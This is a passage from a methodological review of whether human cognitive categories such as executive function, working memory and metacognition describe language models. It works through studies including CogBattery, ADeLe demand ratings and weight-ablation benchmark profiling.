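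Patel and colleagues go further and attribute the failure to the transformer, the network design behind these models, which they say has no explicit mechanism for executive control. Accuracy scores cannot establish that, and Gemma's drift on the n-back task suggests another possible cause. A model can see its earlier answers as it names the colours, so reading a few words instead of naming their colours could make it more likely to do so again. Experimenters could test this by supplying correct answers for the first part of a list.

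Patel also concedes that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, but argues that they would be learning to control one task rather than acquiring general control. *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024) describes a small transformer that was trained on a human working memory task, learned to control what it stored and retrieved, and reached 100 percent accuracy on new examples. The transformer design therefore permits at least some control. But this network also learned only one task, so the result doesn't settle the disputed question of whether such control transfers to other tasks.

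Researchers also disagree about reasoning and tools. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can write and run code that solves the Stroop task perfectly. Patel regards both code and written reasoning as ways around the test, like a person blurring their vision to avoid reading the words, but De Langis and colleagues think written reasoning could eventually serve as an artificial executive function. A test of whether a complete system will follow an instruction should allow the system its normal tools, while a test of whether the network can suppress a habitual response should not, since running code avoids the conflict.

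### When earlier items stay visible

A person who repeats digits has to remember them after they disappear, while a language model can refer back to them in its prompt as it answers. Most people could also copy 50 digits from a page, but that wouldn't count as a working memory span of 50. The models scored perfectly on 50 digits, but the conclusion that they have more working memory than people assumes that copying and remembering are the same ability.

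*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* includes a spatial memory test in which a player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. Eleven people averaged .900 from memory and .981 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record. The paper acknowledges that this removes the need to hold information in mind, and presents the adapted test as a measure of manipulating information. That is reasonable, but manipulating information is only part of what the original test measures.

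The paper also argues that a visible record does not undermine card sorting, because the record never shows the current rule. This is mostly convincing, since the player sees which choices were right but still has to work out why. But people's scores rose from .782 to .838 when they had a record, so the ordinary test probably depends partly on remembering past feedback.

The lack of time pressure creates a different problem for Stroop and flanker tasks, which mainly measure how much longer people take to answer when there is a conflict. People usually still get the answers right. Researchers who test models instead measure accuracy or the probability of the correct answer. Hou and colleagues note that the text versions in CogBattery omit timing and motor demands, although models' Stroop accuracy still fell from .926 to .555 when word and colour conflicted. A text version also has to describe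 the colour in words, so the model chooses between two pieces of text, whereas a person experiences a conflict between reading and seeing.

One way to check whether an adapted test works the same way in models as in people is to compare which versions are hardest for each. In the same paper's spatial memory, card-sorting and abstract reasoning tests, roughly the same versions were hard for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, with rank correlations of .72 and .79. The median correlation among people was .787. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative, so those models probably succeed and fail for different reasons than people do.

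### Which models have taken which tests

The evidence on card sorting conflicts, partly because researchers tested different models. In contrast to de Langis and colleagues' results, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that its ten models did better on card sorting, relative to people, than on its other tests. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the best of them matched or exceeded people when the cards were described in text. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) had also reported human-level card sorting in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*. The low scores of the older open models therefore don't reflect a general limit of language models.

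Inhibition may have improved less. Patel and colleagues ran a smaller Stroop test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 and found only slight gains over the earlier models, according to TechRadar. GPT-5 may seem worse at inhibition than at shifting because the Stroop lists were images, and it often does much worse with images. On the spatial memory test, it scored .631 from images alone and .989 when text accompanied them. Results on the rows of X's suggest that seeing colours was not the problem in the original Stroop experiment, but a fair comparison would test shifting and inhibition in the same format.

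Scores on different tests of shifting have not clearly agreed either. Across the ten models, card sorting scores correlated at only .24 (95 percent interval −.46 to .76) with scores on a test of how well models cope when the task changes during a conversation. The combined score from all three kinds of test correlated at .86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so much of what the tests share may be general ability.

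These studies cannot show whether executive function in models is one ability or several, because none used several tasks each for inhibition, shifting and updating, as Miyake and colleagues did with people. None includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable. The newest leading model in any of them is GPT-5.5, which Ye tested only on switching between tools.

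## Do cognitive test batteries support the categories when many models take them?

To test a category directly, researchers need several tasks under each label and many models to take them. CogBattery provides both. Hou and colleagues gave 54 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) text versions of 13 paradigms, the standard tasks of experimental psychology. They sorted the tasks into five groups according to the research tradition each came from:

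| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Digit span; n-back; operation span |
| Cognitive control | Stroop; flanker; go/no-go (responding to one colour word and holding back on others) |
| Episodic memory | Learning a word list; telling studied words from related ones; remembering who provided information in a story |
| Social reasoning | False belief (inferring what someone wrongly believes); recursive mindreading (what one person thinks another thinks) |
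| Metacognition | Rating confidence in quiz answers; betting on judgements about an artificial grammar |

CogBattery tested 54 models from 23 families, with between 0.36 billion and 141 billion parameters. Three of them reason before answering, and the rest answer directly. None of the models are closed, so the results may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

A battery needs more than one task in each domain to show whether different tests of the same ability agree. *S1CogBench* (2026) has 24 tasks in ten domains, but its metacognition domain contains only a self-assessment task, so it can produce a metacognition score but cannot test for this agreement.

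### Testing the groups

CogBattery's 13 tasks form 78 pairs, 11 within the same group and 67 across groups. If the labels describe real and separate abilities, tasks in the same group should correlate more strongly on average than tasks in different groups. But the average correlation was .021 lower within groups than between them, with a 95 percent interval from −.085 to .066. Correcting for unreliability changed the difference only to −.011.

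Hou and colleagues also tested whether a task's group helps to predict how an unfamiliar model family will score on it. The procedure works as follows:

1. Average the scores within each family and set one family aside.
2. Pick a target task, such as n-back. In the other 22 families, find the first principal component of the remaining 12 tasks, and use it to predict n-back scores.
3. Add a second predictor, the average of the other tasks in the same group (here digit span and operation span), after removing what the first component already explains.
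4. Predict the missing family's n-back score with and without this second predictor.
5. Repeat for every family and every task, which gives 299 predictions of each kind, and compare the errors.

Adding the group labels reduced the typical error from 1.563 to 1.515, an improvement of 3.02 percent. The interval for this improvement runs from −5.85 to 6.01 percent, so the labels might make predictions either worse or better.

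An extra predictor can help even if the labels mean nothing, because almost any average of two or three tasks contains some information. The fair comparison is therefore with arbitrary groups of the same sizes. The number of ways to divide 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two is:

13! / (3!³ × 2!² × 3! × 2!) = 600,600

The terms 3!³ and 2!² remove the order of tasks within each group, and the last two terms remove the order of groups of the same size. Hou and colleagues ran the prediction test on all 600,600 groupings, and 14.62 percent of them, about 88,000, did at least as well as the psychological one. By the usual convention, a grouping would have to beat at least 95 percent of the others to count as better than chance.

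The small improvement also depends on the two metacognition tasks and on one family of DeepSeek models. Prediction was poor overall, with an error above 1.5 standard deviations, while always guessing the average of the other families would usually give an error of about 1. Such a large error suggests that a few families are very unlike the rest, which makes any modest benefit from the labels hard to see.

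Other groupings did no better. Grouping the tasks by response format, with labelled-choice tasks together, improved prediction by 4.63 percent (interval −6.58 to 8.52). Hou and colleagues also tried the groups that best fitted the correlations in the training families, but these improved prediction for the missing family by only 0.80 percent (−4.10 to 11.68). Models' abilities may not form five groups of these sizes, or 22 families may be too few to find groups that also apply to another family.

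### How much grouping could the test detect?

A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have found an effect of the expected size. To check this, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 tables of scores in which tasks from the same group correlated about .16 more strongly than tasks from different groups, a difference taken from a sample of people. In 97 of the tables, no more than 5 percent of random groupings did as well as the true one. But the interval around the improvement in prediction excluded zero in only 26 of them.

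The two main results therefore deserve different weight. The interval would probably have included zero even if the labels grouped models' scores as strongly as people's, so that result is almost uninformative. The comparison with random groupings is much more sensitive, because grouping that strong would have produced a result as weak as 14.62 percent only about 3 times in 100. This is fairly good evidence that the labels don't group models' scores as strongly as people's across the whole battery, although Hou and colleagues designed the simulation after seeing their results. The correlations are consistent with this conclusion, since the upper limit for the difference between them was .066, well below .16.

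Weaker grouping could easily have gone undetected. As Hou and colleagues point out, failing to show that the labels beat random groups does not show that the two are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance on the smallest improvement that would matter, then find an interval that lies entirely below that threshold. If an improvement of 5 percent would be useful, an interval that reaches 6.01 percent does not establish equivalence.

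Averaging over the five groups could also hide a real one. Suppose the three pairs of cognitive control tasks correlated .30 more strongly than unrelated tasks, while the other eight same-group pairs correlated about .11 less strongly. The overall difference would then be zero even though cognitive control was a coherent ability.

### A dimension related to size

The first principal component of the 13 tasks captured 39 percent of the variation between models. It correlated at .80 with the logarithm of parameter count, so size accounts for almost two-thirds of the variation in that component (.80² = .64). The correlation was .84 among models from the same family, so differences between developers do not explain it. When Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size from every task, the first component's share fell to 27 percent.

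This shared dimension is much weaker than the one in ordinary benchmarks, where the first component or factor often captures 75 percent or more of the variation. With 13 tasks, a share of 39 percent means that the average correlation between tasks can't exceed .34, compared with .73 for the tests that Ilić and Gignac analysed. Every task except betting was highly reliable, so noise doesn't explain the gap. The tasks do measure different things, and a single score would leave out most of the variation, but the differences don't match the tasks' labels.

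Statistical tests supported keeping a second dimension, which contrasts n-back and flanker with betting and word-list learning. These four tasks come from four different groups, and the contrast doesn't follow any other pattern that can yet be named. The second dimension was also unstable. When Hou and colleagues recalculated it on resampled model families, its similarity to the original ranged from .42 to .995, where 1 means identical. Adding it to the first dimension did not reliably improve predictions for new families.

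Larger models get higher scores, but they do not consistently behave more like people. The 54 models lost far more accuracy than people did on the Stroop task when word and colour conflicted. Among nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, that excess shrank to .043 and was no longer reliable. On n-back, however, the same nine models still wrongly reported a match for ordinary letters 35 percentage points more often than people did. On the go/no-go task, they never responded when they should have held back, an error people made 21 percent of the time.

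### Do the groups hold together in people?

Failing to find the groups in models would be less surprising if people did not show them either. No human sample took all 13 tasks, but 345 people took digit span, n-back, Stroop, flanker and go/no-go. Of the ten possible pairs of these tasks, four are pairs from the same group. Those four correlated .158 more strongly than the other six in people, but .022 less strongly in models.

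The difference of .180 between people and models has an interval from −.102 to .371, so the data are compatible with models grouping these tasks much less than people do, about as much, or slightly more. Twenty-three families and ten correlations are too few to tell which is true.

A second sample shows how much the answer can depend on scoring. It contains 409 people who took operation span, a word recognition task and a memory test for the sources of information. Here only one pair shares a group. The recognition task has several reasonable scores, and Hou and colleagues tried three:

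| Score for word recognition | Human grouping minus model grouping | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, as in the original study | .249 | .064 to .402 |
| Accuracy over all words | Not reliable | Includes zero |
| Accuracy with each type of word weighted equally | .493 | .195 to .704 |

Even the first row offers little support for the labels. With that score, the two episodic memory tasks correlated less with each other than with operation span in both people and models, though the pattern was weaker in people. An evaluator who published only one of these rows would have reached a different conclusion about whether models share the human grouping, depending on the row.

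Human results are an imperfect standard of comparison for other reasons. The sample of 345 comes from a project by Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, which found almost no relation between behavioural tasks and questionnaires that were both supposed to measure self-regulation. Similarly, *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) notes that people's results on different theory of mind tests agree so poorly that it is doubtful whether theory of mind is one ability. If two social reasoning tasks failed to correlate in models, the tasks themselves might be the reason.

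Some correlations between tasks are stronger in models than in people. Digit span and Stroop, which belong to different groups, correlated at .06 in one human sample and .44 in models. Digit span and n-back are almost uncorrelated in models, so digit span is a better predictor of a model's Stroop score than of its n-back score.

The n-back scores are weak evidence that working memory is not a single ability in models. Only 32 of the 54 models identified matches in the 2-back version reliably better than chance. Of those, 19 had an accuracy below .60, where guessing would give .50, and only the three models that reason before answering reached .80. Sixteen models gave nearly the same answer every time. On ordinary letters that matched nothing, models reported a match 33 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for people. These response patterns repeat across runs, so the scores are reliable,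 but for most of these models the scores probably reflect a tendency to answer "match" or a misunderstanding of the task more than the ability to remember.

The episodic memory tasks changed in a different way when Hou and colleagues converted them to text. In the word-list task, people recalled an average of 7.2 of 16 words after the first reading and about 1.5 more with each further reading. Models started at 13.5 words and then got slightly worse. The list stayed visible in the prompt, so the task measured copying from text more than learning. Scores on tasks in the same group may fail to correlate because models lack the underlying ability, or because the text versions no longer test it. No people took the text versions, so CogBattery can't show which explanation is right.

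### Confidence ratings and bets

The metacognition group has the weakest measures in the battery. One of its tasks asks 80 two-choice knowledge questions and has the model rate its confidence in each answer. The models' stated confidence had a type-2 AUROC of .573, barely above chance (.5), while people reached .714. The gap appeared in 47 of the 54 models and in every model family's average. Models were also overconfident, averaging 86 percent confidence but only 66 percent accuracy.

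Part of the gap comes from a difference in accuracy, because people answered 72 percent of questions correctly. Under standard signal detection assumptions, judges who monitored themselves perfectly at these two levels of accuracy would have AUROCs of about .63 and .69. Accuracy could therefore account for roughly .05 of the .14 gap, and weaker monitoring or reporting could account for the rest. The gap was smaller (.026) in the nine largest models, though an estimate from so few models is imprecise.

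The probabilities that models assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence, which mostly failed to reflect this information. Hou and colleagues reran the direct-answer models and recorded the probability of each option. In the 41 models for which both options appeared often enough among the most likely tokens, these probabilities had an AUROC of .763, slightly above the human level, while stated confidence reached only .569. The researchers chose that threshold after seeing the data, but with 48 models the AUROC for the probabilities was still .705, close to the human level.

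Within a typical model, stated confidence and confidence measured by token probabilities correlated at only .16. The test of the five groups used stated confidence. Scoring the same task by token probabilities could rank the models quite differently, and metacognition might then group with other tasks.

The betting task is even less informative. Thirty-seven models always placed the same bet (the low one for 29 of them), including 15 of the 24 that judged the grammar better than chance. All 37 receive an AUROC of exactly .5 regardless of their metacognitive ability, so more than two-thirds of the models have identical scores on one of the two metacognition tasks. The correlation between the tasks comes mainly from the other 17. CogBattery can therefore provide almost no evidence about whether metacognition is a single ability in models.

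### What smaller batteries add

In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) compared 11 cognitive tests with two large benchmarks and a set of dialogue games. Their taxonomy has two main categories. Executive functions include working memory, cognitive flexibility, planning and several kinds of reasoning. Socio-emotional skills include theory of mind, emotional intelligence and pragmatics (the ability to understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words). The February 2025 version covers eight open models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

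Momentè and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is well suited to small samples. Eight models form 28 pairs. For each pair, two tests either agree or disagree about which model is better, and without ties:

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / 28

The paper correlates the cognitive tests with benchmarks and games but not with one another, though its figures set a minimum for the correlation between two of them. Logical reasoning and pragmatics each correlated at .93 with MMLU, so each test ordered only one of the 28 pairs of models differently from MMLU. The two tests can therefore differ from each other on at most two pairs, which puts their correlation at 24/28 (.86) or higher, even though the taxonomy classes logical reasoning as an executive function and pragmatics as a socio-emotional skill.

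The same reasoning applies to tests within a category. A test of social common sense correlated at −.21 with MMLU, which means the two tests ranked 17 pairs of models in opposite order. Its correlation with pragmatics must therefore lie between −.29 and −.14. Among the executive tests, cognitive flexibility correlated at .14 with MMLU, so its correlation with logical reasoning must lie between .07 and .21. A shared format does not explain why pragmatics correlates more highly with logical reasoning than with social common sense, because the researchers scored all three tests as multiple choice in the same way.

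In these eight models, scores on a social test and a reasoning test were nearly interchangeable, while scores on tests with the same label were barely correlated. CogBattery found the same failure on average, using different tasks. But with so few models, a correlation has to reach about .64 to be statistically significant, so the weak and negative values could easily be due to chance.

Momentè and colleagues instead conclude from their data that games depend more than benchmarks do on working memory and on emotional and social skills. Some of the evidence is weak. Working memory correlated at .50 with MMLU and .62 with a game about tracking who knows what. Only the .62 was significant, but the difference between the two correlations is equivalent to one or two pairs of models switching order. The gap is larger for emotional intelligence, with correlations of .36 and .98. Momentè and colleagues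 call the analysis speculative because nobody had yet carefully designed cognitive tests for language models. The version published in November 2025 keeps the conclusion.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* fills one of CogBattery's gaps by including closed models. It tested ten models on card sorting, spatial memory and Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. The paper concludes that the tests track general capability and also measure distinct abilities beyond it.

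The combined score correlated at .86 with an average of standard benchmarks, so little of it could reflect distinct abilities, and the evidence for them has to come from single tests. The best candidate is the image version of the matrices. It correlated at only .09 with the benchmark average but at .87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, as a measure of a separate ability should. However, only six of the models had ARC-AGI 2 scores, and the correlation depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored .311 while none of the others reached .10. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about .65 among five models, which chance could easily produce. The other comparisons with outside tests were weaker. Spatial memory, for example, correlated at .43 with a test of answering questions after reading a long passage one word at a time.

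The published scores also allow a rough version of Campbell and Fiske's comparison, with spatial memory and matrices as the abilities and text and images as the methods. The easy text version of spatial memory is no use for this, since nine of the ten models got a perfect score, but the hard one separates them:

| Scores compared across ten models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Spatial memory in text and spatial memory in images | .54 |
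| Spatial memory in images and matrices in images | .30 |
| Spatial memory in text and matrices in images | −.14 |

The correlations fall in the order Campbell and Fiske wanted. Sharing an ability raises the correlation more than sharing a format does, and scores that share neither are unrelated. But with ten models, the interval around .54 runs from −.13 to .87, so the result only justifies repeating the comparison on a larger sample.

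The matrices may not measure the same ability in text and image form, though the paper argues that they should because fluid intelligence does not depend on the format of a problem. Grok 4 Fast beat GPT-5 on the multiple-choice text version, .69 to .54, but lost on the image version, .10 to .28. Grok's image score is below the .125 expected from guessing among eight options, so the image version probably measured whether Grok could read the picture at all. The text comparison is also flawed, because Grok answered without reasoning first, and turning reasoning off raised scores on that version in the models tested with and without it.

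## What can task demands, interventions and internal mechanisms add to correlations?

Testing more models would make these correlations more precise, but it would not explain why two scores rise together. Suppose every developer trains models on equal amounts of arithmetic and French, and ten times as much data adds 20 points to each score. Models trained on 1, 10 and 100 units of data might then score 30, 50 and 70 on both tests. The scores would correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis would find a single ability. Yet a developer who left out the French data would get a model good at arithmetic and bad at French, because the two skills are separate and the scores rose together only because developers increased both kinds of data together.

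Correlations can also miss an ability. The ADeLe Team, who develop a method for rating test items, point out that factor analysis cannot find an ability that nearly all models share, or that nearly all lack, because it explains none of the differences between them. If every model in a sample reads English equally well, no reading factor will appear, even if every test requires reading. To address these problems, researchers have studied what each item requires, tested the effects of changing the tasks or the models, and debated what it takes for a test to measure something real.

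### Rating what each item requires

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which starts by rating test items rather than models, using 18 scales. Eleven scales rate cognitive demands, such as attention, logical reasoning and three kinds of metacognition. Five rate demands on knowledge, such as knowledge of natural science. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it would take a competent person.

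Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The designers intend the levels to follow powers of ten, so a group of 1,000 people (10³) should have a better than 95 percent chance of including someone who answers a level-3 item correctly.

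GPT-4o used rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged .86 on an index where researchers generally regard .70 as good.

A model's ability on a scale, such as knowledge of natural science, comes from its success at each level:

1. For each level, keep the items with that rating for natural science and no higher rating on any other scale.
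2. Calculate the share of these items that the model answers correctly.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve to the shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

Llama-3.1-405B answered 62 percent of 3,785 items correctly, and its estimated ability from those items was 4.3 on this scale. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower that percentage to below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each difficulty level would stay the same. The estimate also needs results from only one model, so it does not depend on which other models the researchers tested.

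Studies disagree about whether models can reason, possibly because their tests require very different levels of the same abilities (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026).

But the 18 abilities share a lot of evidence. An item rated 4 for both logical reasoning and abstraction, and lower for everything else, counts toward both. The ADeLe Team's published item counts for the 18 curves add up to 50,590, so the average item counts toward about three abilities. Two of a model's ability scores may therefore be similar partly because they come from the same answers.

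### Does good prediction show that the scales are separate?

The ADeLe researchers trained a program for each of 15 models to predict which items the model would get right. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a 19th, the chance that a guess would fail. The table gives the program's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where .5 is chance. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. Most of the figures come from the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

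| Ratings the program used | New items from familiar tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All 19 | .84 | .747 |
| 11 broader ratings | .825 | .745 |
| The six most useful ratings | .811 | .742 |
| Unusualness, length and guessing only | .742 | .644 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | .729 | About .70 |

All 19 ratings together give good predictions. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, scoring .79 compared with .81 for the ratings.

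This success is only weak evidence for 18 separate abilities. On new benchmarks, six ratings predict almost as well as 19. On familiar tasks, three ratings unrelated to any faculty provide much of the predictive power. Six ratings do predict clearly better than one, but this could be because models have several abilities or because several ratings together measure a single kind of difficulty more precisely than one can.

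The ADeLe paper argues against dropping scales because the most useful ones differ between model families. Logical reasoning was the second most useful rating for Llama models but was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's reasoning models. Such a difference would be expected if the families had different strengths. However, when two ratings are closely related, the program can rely on either, so their relative importance is partly arbitrary.

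Across the items, most pairs of demand scales had low or moderate correlations, but two pairs had correlations above .8. Both involved the scale for forming concepts, learning and abstraction, which is also strongly related to logical reasoning and metacognition. The lower correlations show that benchmarks contain items that require one thing without another, but not that models vary separately in their ability to meet those demands. For example, some items could require only arithmetic and others only French, even if every model were as good at one as at the other.

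The most useful rating overall was for "calibrating knowns and unknowns", a form of metacognition. But the researchers scored only whether each answer was correct, not whether the model knew it was correct. High ability on this scale therefore means accuracy on items that seem to require self-knowledge. As with other metacognition scores, accuracy could explain the result.

Good prediction also does not establish which list of abilities is correct. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to six AI systems but used a different list of 18 capabilities, grouped into memory, executive control, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They first checked that their procedure could recover the abilities of simulated agents. This is a valuable check on the method, but it cannot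 show that real systems have the listed abilities.

The ADeLe Team consider the initial choice of taxonomy fairly unimportant, provided that researchers build predictive models to test it. Some taxonomies are clearly worse than others, though. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals, reached only .66 on familiar tasks. The team's view is sensible for forecasting, but it means that several incompatible taxonomies could pass the test, so passing cannot establish that any one of them names distinct abilities.

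All 15 models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the most accurate was OpenAI's o1. The best of them answered many items correctly even at level 5, so finding the limits of current models would require harder items.

### Changing one feature of a task

Ratings are most informative when items differ in one demand and match in the others, but existing benchmarks rarely contain such items. The ADeLe Team found that nine of the 14 benchmarks it checked measured none of the demands their designers claimed. The standard was strict, because a benchmark had to cover a range of levels of a demand to count as measuring it. Still, an evaluator who wants to isolate an ability will usually have to write new items.

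Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should learn how to test alternative explanations from psychologists who study infants and animals. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, then mostly reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. Another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only when it was helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants showed no preference. The dispute continued for years, and in 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

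Mitchell and Martha Lewis used the same approach to test analogies in GPT-3 and later GPT models. In a typical problem, "abc" changes to "abd", and the model has to change "pqrs" in the same way. They then rearranged the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did substantially worse. The new versions require the same kind of analogy, so the drop suggests that the original scores depended partly on familiarity with the alphabet. The result may not hold for newer models.

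Accuracy can also hide how a model reached its answer. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which they had to infer a rule from coloured grids and apply it to a new one. The models received the colours as numbers. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers, which people never saw. An accuracy score would overstate the models' abstract reasoning in those cases. It would understate it in some cases where they received images, because a model sometimes stated the right rule but misjudged the size of the grid.

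Mitchell mainly asks whether models have an ability at all, but controlled variations of a problem could also test whether two abilities are separate. An evaluator could write a basic problem, a version with more facts to remember, and a version with more steps of inference. If the extra facts lower model A's score much more than model B's, and the extra steps lower B's score much more than A's, a single ability could not easily explain both results. This would be strong evidence that memory and inference are separate, even if their scores correlated across models.

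### Disabling part of a model

Researchers can also change the model and keep the task the same. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to disable one ability at a time and measure the effect on ten benchmarks. They began with ten abilities, including deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge and contextual recall (finding details in a passage). They used o4-mini to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers shown a sample of the questions picked the intended ability 92.2 percent of the time.

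The next step was to find the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that matter most for each ability. Kim and colleagues estimated the importance of a weight θ from how quickly the model's error L on the ability's questions changes with that weight:

Importance = |(∂L/∂θ) × θ|

This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They then set the top 1.024 percent of weights to zero but left intact the attention layers, which link words to one another. In a test of contextual recall, when they also zeroed weights in the attention layers, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.3 to 10.2 percent and the model's writing became incoherent. With those layers intact, accuracy fell only to 73.5 percent.

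The ability impact score is the share of a model's advantage over guessing that disappears:

Impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

If accuracy on a four-choice test falls from 65 to 61 percent, the impact is 4/40 = .10.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, performance on most benchmarks depended on several sets of weights, and the expected set was often not the most important. Disabling the weights for quantitative reasoning had an impact of .060 on GSM8K's arithmetic problems, compared with .091 for long-term knowledge. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the impact was .019 for deductive reasoning and .033 for both temporal reasoning and common sense.

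Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark labels are poor descriptions of what the benchmarks test. That may be right, but another possible explanation is that the weights don't correspond to the abilities. All the questions have the same format and the same author, so the most important weights may include many that any multiple-choice question requires. The paper doesn't report two checks that would help. Disabling an equal number of weights at random would show how much damage any such change causes, and giving the altered models the original questions would show whether each change mainly harms the ability it targets.

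The impact scores are also rough. Disabling contextual recall reduced accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9 to 12.0 percent. The paper's formula gives an impact of .33 for this drop, but the published score is .088. Some changes slightly improved accuracy on LogiQA, which Kim and colleagues attribute to irrelevant abilities interfering. Based on the published scores, these improvements were less than one percentage point, so chance could explain them.

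The paper repeated the analysis on Qwen and Mistral models and reports an average similarity of .64 between the models' profiles, on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not show that the three models use their abilities in the same way, because under the published formula two lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a similarity above .8.

### Double dissociation

Even a well-controlled intervention can mislead on its own. Suppose that disabling some of a model's weights lowers its score on a hard test from 60 to 40 percent and on an easy test from 99 to 97 percent. The weights may support an ability that only the hard test requires, or the hard test may be more sensitive to any damage. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one change harms performance on test A but not test B, and another harms performance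 on B but not A. A difference in sensitivity alone cannot produce that pattern.

The impact scores that Kim and colleagues published for Llama contain a fairly clean example. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so a difference in format does not explain it:

| Weights disabled | Impact on ARC-Challenge (science questions) | Impact on Logical Deduction (ordering puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | .040 | .011 |
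| Quantitative reasoning | .012 | .069 |

However, there are 2,025 ways to choose two abilities and two benchmarks from this study, and some are likely to show striking patterns by chance. The effects are also small, since an impact of .040 on ARC-Challenge is at most three percentage points. The example is a reason to repeat the experiment on more than one model, with these two abilities chosen in advance.

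The evidence for separating accuracy from monitoring is better, although it comes from two studies. Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini, which improved its monitoring but barely changed its accuracy. Cacioli raised the temperature, which lowered accuracy but barely changed monitoring in three of four models. Together these results come close to a double dissociation. The two studies used different models and different measures of monitoring, so a stronger test would make both changes to the same model and measure monitoring the same way.

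The ADeLe profiles suggest a similar split between knowledge and reasoning. Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step, including one with only 7 billion parameters, scored clearly higher on logical and quantitative reasoning. Desai and colleagues found no such split, perhaps because most of their models could not reason at length. But the ADeLe comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the sample does not include versions of the small reasoning models from before that training.

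A double dissociation shows that two tests depend on partly different things, but those things need not be the abilities in a taxonomy. If one set of weights handles French and another handles English, disabling each in turn would produce a double dissociation between arithmetic in French and arithmetic in English. This would not show that they are two kinds of mathematical ability. To rule out such explanations, researchers need several tests of each ability, and each intervention has to affect all the tests of one ability more than the tests of the other.

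### What must a valid test show?

Whether interventions are necessary at all depends on what validity means. Freiesleben compares three accounts, which set different conditions for saying that a benchmark measures reasoning:

- **Nomological.** Reasoning scores must correlate with other scores as a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl proposed predicts.
- **Inferential.** Samuel Messick (1989) and later Michael Kane applied validity to the conclusions people draw from scores. An evaluator who uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms must justify that use.
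- **Causal.** Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) require that reasoning exist and that differences in reasoning cause the differences in scores.

Freiesleben considers the causal account too demanding for language models. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or facts about a place, but have not reliably linked a mechanism to anything as broad as reasoning. He also rejects the view that only people can have capabilities, because describing models as having capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

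He objects that the inferential account offers little help in deciding what reasoning is. Kane himself accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a network. The nomological account provides one without requiring proof that reasoning exists inside a model.

Borsboom's first reply is that the networks in psychology are too sparse to identify a single construct. Freiesleben answers that this is a practical problem, and a smaller one for AI, because evaluators can give the same models far more tests than any person would take. Borsboom's stronger reply is that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." For example, a network that predicted a high correlation between arithmetic and French scores would fit the data perfectly even if no common ability caused the scores. More tests would not help if developers always trained both skills together.

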